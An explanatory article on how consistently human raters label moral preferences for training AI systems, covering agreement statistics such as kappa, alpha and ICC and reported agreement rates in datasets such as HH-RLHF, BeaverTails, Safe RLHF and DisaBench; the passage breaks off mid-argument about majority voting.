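# Test-retest reliability and inter-rater agreement of moral preference labels

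## What a moral preference label is and how its consistency is measured

A moral preference label is a recorded human judgment on ethically loaded material. It is usually a choice between two options, such as two chatbot answers, and sometimes a rating, such as a harmfulness score. Companies that build AI systems collect many of these labels, train their systems on them and test the trained systems against further labels. The people who give the labels are called raters here, though many papers call them annotators or labelers.

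Raters often disagree with one another, and a rater who sees the same question twice sometimes gives different answers. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' labels match on the same items. Test-retest reliability is how closely one rater's labels match when they judge the same items again later.

The inconsistency has three possible explanations. It may be noise, variation that carries no information about anyone's moral views. It may be substantive disagreement, where raters hold different moral views and each would give the same answers next month. Or many raters may have had no settled preference and answered only because the task required it. A developer who thinks the inconsistency is noise has reason to use the majority's label. But if raters disagree, using that label discards the minority's moral views, and if many had no settled preference, their labels may not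 be worth counting.

### Three forms of label

MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 pairs of model answers, contains the kind of label most common in AI training. Four raters compare two answers to a user's prompt, and each records a tie or a preference for one answer as slightly or much better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from MultiPref in which the prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the premise and calls physical discipline unacceptable, while the other starts to list methods. A rater who picks between them takes a position on how people may treat animals, and perhaps also on whether a chatbot should correct its user.

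The options can also be people. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and was obese. The responses split almost evenly, with 52.9% for patient A.

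A rating places a single item on a scale. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts, of the sort a user might send to an AI system, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A question about today's weather in Seattle served as the example for 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders as the example for 100. Participants used their own values to score prompts between these extremes. Their scores varied widely on a prompt that asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

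None of these items has an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, notes that preference datasets in general use comparative judgments in place of ground-truth outputs.

### How labels train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard route from such labels to the behaviour of a language model. A developer collects many labelled pairs and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. In it, the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

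P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Before training, developers often keep only the majority's choice when several raters have labelled the same pair, as Zhang and colleagues note.

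The same formula can describe a single person. Boerstler and colleagues treated a patient's score as a weighted sum of features, such as years gained and dependents, and estimated separate weights for each participant. Under this formula, a 73% chance of choosing A can mean either that one rater picks A on 73% of occasions or that 73% of raters always pick A.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three assumptions a developer makes in this procedure: that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Research on disagreement has mostly challenged the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two, at least for value-laden questions, though they grant that many RLHF tasks with one clearly better answer plausibly satisfy all three.

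### Agreement with others, agreement with oneself, and correctness

Raters who disagree with one another may still be consistent with themselves. For example, two people with opposed convictions about animals may disagree on every prompt about pets while each gives the same answers both times. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) therefore propose in *Consistency is Key* that the two measures be read together. When raters disagree with one another but agree with themselves, the labels probably reflect different and perhaps equally valid perspectives. When they also disagree with themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless. High agreement on both measures suggests a straightforward task. Raters should rarely agree with one another but not with themselves, unless something like a shift in public opinion occurs between the two rounds of labelling.

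The scheme is sensible, but its first test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the test items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. They hardly agreed on how to sort them, and their final categories were not significantly related to the measured agreement. The test was small, with 16 raters and 50 items for each of four tasks. The scheme may have failed because it is hard for an outsider to tell why people disagree about an item.

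Neither kind of agreement guarantees that a label is correct, in the sense that it records what the task was meant to record. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", where someone else would read it as "emotionally supportive". This rater may repeat every label on a retest and still be judging something other than what the developer intended. With moral labels, people also dispute whether a contested item has a correct answer at all.

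### Measuring agreement on choices

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If only two of three raters prefer answer A, one of the three pairs agrees, and the item scores 0.33.

Raters would agree on some items even if they labelled at random. Two raters choosing between two equally likely options would agree half the time. Chance agreement is much higher when one label is far more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a label that fits 95% of items. Two raters who assigned it at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

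Kappa statistics subtract this chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, takes the observed agreement Po and the chance agreement Pe, and computes what share of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Pe is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two raters' frequencies for that label. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of answer pairs, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Then Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. With different label frequencies, the same rate of agreement can give a different kappa. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, the raters also agree on 70% of items, but one uses a label for 30% of items and the other uses it for 40%, so kappa is 0.348.

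Harm labels are often much more lopsided than that. Take two raters who each label the same 200 answers, and who each call 90% of them harmless:

| | Rater 2: harmless | Rater 2: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmless | 165 | 15 |
| Rater 1: harmful | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, about 0.17. The raters with the higher percentage agreement have the lower kappa, which some statisticians regard as a paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend this result, arguing that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is rare, the test is whether raters agree on the rare one. Here rater 1 called 20 answers harmful, and rater 2 agreed on only 5 of them. For a developer who collects labels to find harmful answers, the kappa of 0.17 is more useful than the 85% agreement, even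 though most of the 200 labels may well be right.

Other corrections for chance agreement can give very different values. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, lists Gwet's AC1 as a more stable alternative for lopsided data. AC1 estimates chance agreement with a different formula, and its value for the table above is 0.82.

Cohen's kappa also counts all disagreements alike, which wastes information when the options have an order. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement according to its size:

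weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

MultiPref's labels form a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Zhang and colleagues use quadratic weights, so a disagreement between the two ends of the scale counts sixteen times as much as one between neighbouring steps.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing labels. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, such as 0 or 1 for plain choices or the squared difference for numerical ratings. Alpha estimates chance from the pooled labels of all raters, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. For two raters with complete data, the formulas in Artstein and Poesio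 give slightly different values for alpha and kappa, although James treats the two as equal. In Artstein and Poesio's example with 70% agreement, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348. The gap grows as the two raters' label frequencies move further apart.

### Measuring agreement on ratings and repeated questions

For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

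ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance arises because some people score everything more severely than others. Suppose a set of harm ratings has an item variance of 300, a rater variance of 200 and a residual variance of 500. The ICC is then 300 / 1,000 = 0.30. A researcher who cares only whether raters rank the prompts alike can leave out the rater variance, which gives 300 / 800 = 0.375.

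A third version of the ICC describes the average of several raters instead of a single one, and it can be much higher. If k raters score each item, the reliability of their average is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the single-rater value. With 100 raters and a single-rater ICC of 0.30, the reliability of the average is 0.98. A new panel of 100 people would then produce nearly the same averages, but two individual members could still be far apart on most prompts. An ICC is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless its version is stated.

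The test-retest correlation is the ordinary correlation between first and second answers. Researchers can compute it over items, when one rater scores many prompts twice, or over people, when many respondents answer the same question twice. In both cases, a uniform shift in scores does not change it. If a rater scores every prompt 20 points lower the second time, the correlation is still 1, even though a prompt that went from 60 to 40 has crossed the middle of the scale. A change from one side of the middle to the other is called a reversal.

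Boerstler and colleagues measure the consistency of repeated choices by response stability, the share of presentations in which a participant chose the patient he or she chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. With two options, stability always lies between 50% and 100%.

Such percentages can make participants look more consistent than they are. A participant who tossed a coin at each of ten presentations would average about 62%, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. With only two presentations, the average would be 75%. Response stability is also generally higher than self-agreement. Someone with a steady 80% chance of choosing patient A gives matching answers on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

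### Why "moderate" agreement is a convention

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. Many of these words come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled kappas between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial". Most computational linguists have followed a stricter rule from Krippendorff, which requires more than 0.8 and allows tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff later treated 0.8 as the bare minimum. Artstein and Poesio, who trace this history, call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". For example, a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

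These cut-offs are not based on how much harm unreliable labels do in a particular use. They also don't adjust for how lopsided the labels are, so the raters above with 85% agreement fall in the "slight" range, while those with 70% are on the border of "moderate".

Artstein and Poesio discuss simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which kappa-like coefficients poorly predicted how well a model would learn from the labels. Very noisy labels did little damage when the disagreements had no pattern, but even fairly reproducible labels did harm when the disagreements had a pattern that a model could learn. James recommends that researchers publish a confidence interval with the coefficient and examine which items and groups of raters the disagreement comes from, which is more informative than describing the level of agreement with an adjective.

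### One agreement rate, two readings

Suppose that two raters agree on 63% of answer pairs. One explanation is that raters make mistakes. Each pair has a correct label, and each rater independently reports it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 63% then implies that p is about 0.755, so raters get roughly one label in four wrong, and the majority vote of a large enough panel would be correct.

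Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. Every rater would give the same answer to a pair on any later day, but on each pair 75.5% of raters favour one answer and 24.5% favour the other. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, so the probability of agreement is 0.755² + 0.245², which is again 63%.

Adding raters does not separate mistakes from real disagreement. If a developer asks 1,000 people once about a pair, about 755 choose the same answer, whether the other 245 slipped or meant what they said. Correcting for chance does not separate the two cases either. If the favoured answer appears equally often on the left and on the right, kappa is 0.26 in both. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the labels also puts the favoured answer ahead by about 1.13 in both. At most, a single round may hint at real disagreement when the same people are in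 the minority on item after item, since independent errors would not cluster in that way. But people who misread the instructions in the same way would cluster too, and people with firm views may not split into the same groups on every item.

Researchers therefore need a second round of labels to distinguish error from firm disagreement. A rater who makes errors independently in each round will match their own earlier labels on only 63% of the pairs, while a rater with firm views will match all of them. Self-agreement of 63% would still not show whether the rater had misreported a view or had none. Researchers seldom collect a second round. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

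## How often raters agree in public preference datasets

Since 2022, researchers have usually reported that two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers pick the same one about 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The raters, questions and scoring rules differ between these reports, so a dataset with a higher rate doesn't necessarily have better labels or easier moral questions.

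### HH-RLHF and the 63% figure

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") is a public set of labelled conversations from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Paid online crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

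The Anthropic researchers later judged about 320 of these pairs themselves, and their choices matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor agreement. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) wrongly gives this figure as the agreement rate among the crowdworkers. With only about 320 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because a model they had trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices was several points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set.

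New raters matched the HH-RLHF labels even less often. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through the online panel Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs from a pool of 300. They agreed with the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. Wu compares this with the 63%, but the two tests differ. Wu used only pairs with fairly short answers and conversations, and asked which answer was better. The HH-RLHF test set also includes pairs where the original crowdworker was looking for the more harmful answer, so some participants probably judged by a different standard. The original crowdworkers had also written the user's side of the conversation and knew what they wanted from it, while Wu's participants, like Anthropic's researchers, could only read it.

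Bai and colleagues note that agreement for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022, was higher than their own 63%, but they give no number. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rate of 76% among OpenAI's annotators, apparently for this model. The 76% needs checking against OpenAI's paper because the same passage misdescribes the Anthropic figure.

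### Other datasets with published agreement

Researchers at Peking University asked raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. More than 70 crowdworkers checked a language model's answers against 14 categories of harm and marked each answer safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same scheme and also had raters rank answers by overall preference.

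People and an AI model jointly labelled the related dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) credit this with higher consistency than in BeaverTails, but their description of the process does not quantify the gain. Even an exact figure would be hard to compare with the other figures, because raters who work from the same AI suggestions may agree with the AI regardless of what they would have said unaided.

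Zhang and colleagues calculated rater agreement for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, contains about 12,000 pairs of answers, and three to five raters score each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's scores for the two answers in a pair as that rater's preference.

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) wrote 175 prompts about disability for *DisaBench* and collected answers to each from three language models. Their four raters had personal experience of disability and expertise in areas such as accessibility and AI testing. All four rated how harmful each prompt was, and two of them labelled each of the 525 answers harmful or safe.

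Two smaller tests are useful for their methods. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave the same 209 pairs of answers to two groups of raters. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) compares two ways of labelling messages about vaccines.

A dash in the table means that the treatment of ties is unclear.

| Dataset and year | Source | What raters judged | Raters compared | Agreement | Ties | Moral items separate? |
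|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful, or more harmful | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | None; weakest preferences dropped | No |
| HH-RLHF, new labels from 2026 | Wu | Which answer is better | New participants with recorded labels | 56.1% | None | No |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Model answers | Annotators with one another | 76%, second-hand | – | No |
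| BeaverTails, 2023 | Ji, Liu and colleagues | Whether an answer is safe | Crowdworkers with one another | 81.68% | Not applicable | Yes |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Ji, Liu and colleagues | Helpfulness ranking | Crowdworkers with one another | 62.39% | – | Yes |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Ji, Liu and colleagues | Harmlessness ranking | Crowdworkers with one another | 60.91% | – | Yes |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness ranking | Crowdworkers with one another | 69.00% | –; raters could reject invalid pairs | Yes |
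| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Dai and colleagues | Harmlessness ranking | Crowdworkers with one another | 66.53% | –; raters could reject invalid pairs | Yes |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Dai and colleagues | One overall preference | Crowdworkers with one another | 61.65% | – | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 2024 | Ji, Hong and colleagues | Safety, helpfulness and harmlessness | People working jointly with an AI model | "Higher consistency", no number | – | Labels yes, agreement no |
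| MultiPref, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Which answer is better, and by how much | Four raters per pair | weighted kappa 0.268 | Middle step of the scale | No |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Helpfulness of each answer, 1 to 5 | Three to five raters per pair | weighted kappa 0.389 | Equal scores count as a tie | No |
| Vaccine messages, 2024 | *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* | Which message is better | Crowdworkers with one another | 57.3% | "Equal" allowed | No |
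| 209-item test, 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Which answer is better | Trained staff with outside raters | 70% | "Same" allowed | No moral categories listed |
| DisaBench, 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Harmfulness of a prompt, 1 to 5 | Four raters | alpha 0.632 | Not applicable | Yes |
| DisaBench, 2026 | Kim and colleagues | Whether an answer is harmful | Two raters per answer | mean kappa 0.31 | Not applicable | Yes |

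Even when two of these rows report the same statistic, they can be hard to rank. HelpSteer2 has a higher weighted kappa than MultiPref and fewer pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly (24% against 39%). But raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 15% of HelpSteer2's pairs and only 11% of MultiPref's. A developer who worries mainly about that kind of conflict would rank MultiPref higher.

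### Ties

The agreement rate depends heavily on whether raters may call two answers equal. Yan and colleagues compared trained in-house raters with outside raters hired from the general public. For each of 209 pairs of answers, each group judged the first answer better than, the same as or worse than the second. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group preferred one of the answers and the other group called them equal.

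The groups failed to match on 30% of pairs, but most of these mismatches were about whether there was a difference worth recording. A reader who saw only the 30% figure would probably imagine much more conflict than there was.

Yan and colleagues also give figures for the better and worse verdicts alone, of which 77% match and 6.5% are opposite. The other 16.5% can only be ties, so the researchers seem to have kept every pair on which one particular group named a winner, even if the other group called it a tie. Without those ties, the groups would have matched on 92% of pairs (77 / 83.5).

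Banning ties would have changed the agreement rate again. Opposite verdicts make up 4.5% of all pairs and 6.5% of the pairs that Yan and colleagues kept, which implies that they kept about 69%. The groups chose the same winner on 77% of the kept pairs, or 53% of all pairs. At least one group saw a tie on another 42% of all pairs. If raters who saw no difference had guessed, the groups would have matched on half of that 42%, and total agreement would have been 53% + 21% = 74%.

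The same opinions can therefore produce agreement of 70%, 74%, 77% or 92%. The pairs covered general knowledge, logical reasoning, tables and mathematics, so these figures are weak evidence about moral labels, but the same arithmetic applies to any labels with a tie option.

Crowdworkers labeling HH-RLHF could not mark ties, but they could indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest strength, which removed many pairs that the crowdworkers saw as near-ties. This filter could not remove pairs on which a crowdworker had a clear preference and a researcher had almost none. Such pairs probably account for some of the 37% of comparisons on which crowdworkers and researchers disagreed, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published rate.

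### How the question is put

The question format can affect the agreement rate more than the subject does. In the first round of labelling for *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, annotators agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two messages directly, but only 44.2% when they scored one message at a time. Direct comparison may be easier, but the number of options also matters, because two raters who guess are less likely to match when a scale has more values. A fair comparison would need to correct for chance agreement.

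BeaverTails has the opposite pattern. Its raters agreed on 81.68% of judgments about whether a single answer was safe, but on only 60.91% of judgments about which of two answers was more harmless. The material probably explains the gap, since the questions were meant to provoke harmful answers and raters marked 55% of the answers unsafe. Two people can agree that two sets of instructions for a theft are both unsafe and still disagree about which is worse.

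Neither labels nor rankings are always more reliable. The same raters can have high agreement when they label answers using two broad categories and written rules, but low agreement when they must rank two similar answers. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the relevant figure is the agreement rate for those comparisons. BeaverTails' 82% is the agreement rate for its labels, and it is easy to misread as the reliability of its harmlessness preferences.

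### Selection of raters, labels and items

OpenAI screened its annotators partly for agreement with one another, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A high agreement rate among them is therefore to be expected. Anthropic chose its regular crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. This difference in hiring may explain some of the gap between 76% and 63%.

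Filtering after collection can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, who worked with a fuller set of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, note that the original public release of about 10,000 leaves out samples with high disagreement. If all of the roughly 2,000 missing pairs were among the 24% with diverging preferences, such pairs would make up only about 9% of the public release. The real effect may be smaller, but measuring agreement on the public release alone would overestimate how much the raters agreed.

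Researchers can also check labels by inspecting them instead of labeling the pairs independently. Dai and colleagues inspected 10% of their data and approved at least 90% of the crowdworkers' labels. The approval rate fell below 80% when the crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. Both rates are far above the 63% match between researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic, although both teams describe their figures as researcher-crowdworker agreement. The most likely reason is that an inspector only has to find an existing label acceptable, while a researcher who labels the pair from scratch has to make the same choice as the crowdworker.

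Agreement depends at least as much on the choice of items. Anthropic's researchers compiled a set of comparisons to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75% on it. People chose the intended answers in that set more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. Comparisons designed to have a better answer should be easier to judge than two samples from the same model, which may differ only slightly.

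Yan and colleagues write that consistency with experts was about 70% for outside human raters and dropped to about 64% for AI raters, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The human figure covers all 209 pairs, while the AI figure covers 85 selected pairs, mostly ones on which the experts and the outside raters had disagreed. On those 85 pairs, the AI matched the experts 64% of the time and the outside raters 44% of the time. The outside raters must have matched the experts far less often on these pairs than on the full set, so the comparison cannot show that AI raters are less consistent with experts than people are.

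### Rare labels

DisaBench has a lower kappa than its raw agreement would suggest because its two raters called most answers safe, which makes chance agreement high. They gave the same label to 382 of the 525 answers, or 72.8%, well above the 63% for HH-RLHF. Kim and colleagues report that 17.5% of the agreed answers, or 67, were labeled harmful. Each of the 143 disputed answers adds one more "harmful" label, for a total of 277 out of 1,050, or 26%. Chance agreement is then 0.264² + 0.736² = 0.61, and kappa is (0.728 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), about 0.30, in line with the reported mean of 0.31. The raters agreed less often on the rarer label. When one called an answer harmful, the other did so only 48% of the time.

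In BeaverTails, safe and unsafe labels were almost equally common, so chance agreement was about 51%. Its 81.68% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. The two datasets differ by only 9 percentage points in raw agreement, but BeaverTails has about twice the kappa.

BeaverTails' raters aren't necessarily twice as reliable as DisaBench's, because they judged answers to openly provocative questions using a list of 14 harms. DisaBench's raters often had to judge subtler issues, such as whether an answer pitied a disabled person or ignored a disability that mattered.

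The two DisaBench rows in the table also can't be ranked against each other. The alpha of 0.632 comes from four raters who scored prompts on a five-point scale, where small disagreements normally lower alpha less than large ones. DisaBench also deliberately included both everyday and hostile prompts, which gave raters large differences to detect. The mean kappa of 0.31 comes from pairs of raters who made a binary judgment about each answer, and the individual kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

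The raters also differed in severity, with median harmfulness scores for prompts ranging from 2 to 4 out of 5, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. People who rank harms the same way but set different thresholds for calling something harmful would often disagree on a harmful-or-safe label. This may explain part of the low kappa, although the kappa was calculated for answers rather than prompts.

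### Do raters agree less on moral items?

Only BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and DisaBench allow a comparison within one dataset, where at least the raters and the material stay the same. The other datasets in the table have either a single agreement figure for all items or no moral items to separate out. Zhang and colleagues trace some disagreements in MultiPref to refusals and safety, but they do not calculate a separate kappa for those pairs.

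In the two Peking University datasets, agreement on harmlessness is slightly lower than on helpfulness:

| Dataset | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 62.39% | 60.91% | 1.48 points |
| Safe RLHF | 69.00% | 66.53% | 2.47 points |

The difference is in the same direction both times, but it is small, and the two projects share researchers and methods. It is also smaller than the gap between the datasets on the same question (6.6 points for helpfulness and 5.6 for harmlessness).

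Neither column is purely moral or purely non-moral. Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about how to become a serial killer. By their definitions, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless. A rater who finds it absurd to call the complete answer "helpful" may not follow the instruction, which would bring moral judgment into the helpfulness ranking. In the harmlessness ranking, raters partly applied a list of harms that the researchers had written, so their agreement reflects how similarly they applied the list as well as how similar their own moral views were.

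BeaverTails also required raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. If all raters of a pair used the same safety labels, this rule decided some harmlessness comparisons for them. For example, if it decided a fifth of the comparisons, with full agreement on those, agreement on the rest would be (60.91 − 20) / 80, or 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If raters used different safety labels, their earlier disagreements about safety would instead have carried over into the rankings. The small gap between agreement on helpfulness and on harmlessness could therefore be misleading in either direction.

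The drop is larger when raters have to combine the two qualities. In Safe RLHF, agreement on one overall preference was 61.65%, about 5 points below agreement on harmlessness and 7 points below agreement on helpfulness. Dai and colleagues think the tension between the two goals confuses crowdworkers. The agreement rates are also consistent with crowdworkers understanding the task but giving different weights to helping a user and preventing harm. That would be a moral disagreement, and asking about each quality separately would hide it without resolving it.

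DisaBench shows a sharper difference in agreement between describing a prompt and judging it. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.858 for identifying which type of disability a prompt concerned, 0.632 for harmfulness, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for three measures of severity. The high agreement on disability type makes it unlikely that the raters were simply inattentive. But the authors had written each prompt about one area of disability, so the text often contained the answer. A harder descriptive question might have produced much lower agreement.

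Agreement also varied among the moral categories. Raters agreed most on whether an answer risked physical harm or contained stereotypes. They agreed least on pity (kappa 0.09) and on erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it is relevant (kappa 0.18). Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to contested community norms on such matters. This explanation is plausible, but the two categories contain only 33 and 30 answers, and kappas from so few labels are unstable.

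These datasets give little evidence that moral labels are always much less reliable than other preference labels. Raters agreed only slightly less about which answer was more harmful than about which was more helpful. Agreement was much lower when raters had to weigh two values against each other or decide whether something subtle counted as harm. This pattern is tentative because none of the datasets matches moral and non-moral items for difficulty.

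### Almost no repeated items

Every agreement figure in the table compares different people or groups, so none measures test-retest reliability, but PRISM, a dataset covered later, contains some repeated items.

Developers have a practical reason to collect few labels per item, since on a fixed budget each second label means one fewer new item labelled. The training data for the vaccine messages contain one label per message, to maximise diversity. The first release of BeaverTails, with about 30,000 answers, also has one crowdworker per answer, which is too few to calculate agreement. The larger release has an average of 3.34 labels per answer, all from different crowdworkers.

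The same comparison would not normally come up twice in HH-RLHF, because crowdworkers wrote their own messages and the model produced new answers at every turn. Anthropic could still have sent some finished conversations back to the crowdworkers who wrote them and asked them to choose again. A few hundred repeated comparisons would have been enough to compare how often crowdworkers matched their own earlier choices with how often the researchers matched those choices.

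## The view that disagreement is error around a recoverable label

On the first of the three views, each pair of answers has a correct label, and a rater who chooses the other label has made an error. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the correct label as the one a developer would obtain if raters made no errors. A developer who holds this view tries to recover the correct label by writing clearer instructions, choosing better raters or combining several raters' labels.

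### Why raters would miss a correct label

Some disagreement certainly comes from mistakes. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) list lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and slips by raters or administrators, and add that long or complex tasks cause errors through fatigue. A misclick enters the training data with the same weight as a careful judgment. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are often corrupted or inconsistent, though that range may well include honest disagreement.

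*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes careless labelling with a simple model. A committed rater chooses each answer with an ideal probability, and an uncommitted one chooses at random. Suppose a rater is committed 80% of the time and the ideal probability of choosing answer A is 90%. The rater then chooses A 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). Carelessness moves the figure towards 50% but leaves A the more likely choice, so a developer with enough labels can still identify A as the preferred answer.

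The view is strongest when the raters' job is to apply someone else's judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the extension model, because raters extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers don't have time to decide. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If a company's policy says that a chatbot must refuse a certain request, a rater who prefers the helpful answer has mislabelled the pair, even if the policy is morally mistaken.

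Coyne also accepts treating disagreement as error when labels are evidence about an objective fact, but rejects it when they are evidence about a community's standards, because the spread of opinion is then what the developer wants to measure.

### Clearer instructions and selected raters

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether more guidance produces better labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The same raters checked three similar sets of preference pairs, each under different conditions. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its benchmark scores. The starting model scored 71.0.

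| What raters had | Reward model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a guideline for each pair and a description of what the user wanted | 72.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The guidelines added 0.7 points, but models trained on the three sets had already differed by 0.6 points before the experiment. The full protocol made a much larger difference. It required raters to look up factual claims and have an AI system run any code, so some of the gain probably came from questions with checkable answers. Looking up facts helps less when a rater has to decide whether a joke about disability is harmful.

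Vague instructions may still lower agreement on moral labels. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labelers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of harm, and suspects that such ambiguity partly explains the low agreement in many datasets. A developer could remove this source of disagreement by telling labelers whose standard to apply.

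Choosing raters is riskier because it can change the verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's harm verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are better if the removed raters were merely careless, but not if those raters also tended to hold particular views.

### What majority voting can recover

The argument for combining labels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows.

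Take the accuracy of 75.5% that would explain an agreement rate of 63%. Three raters produce the correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

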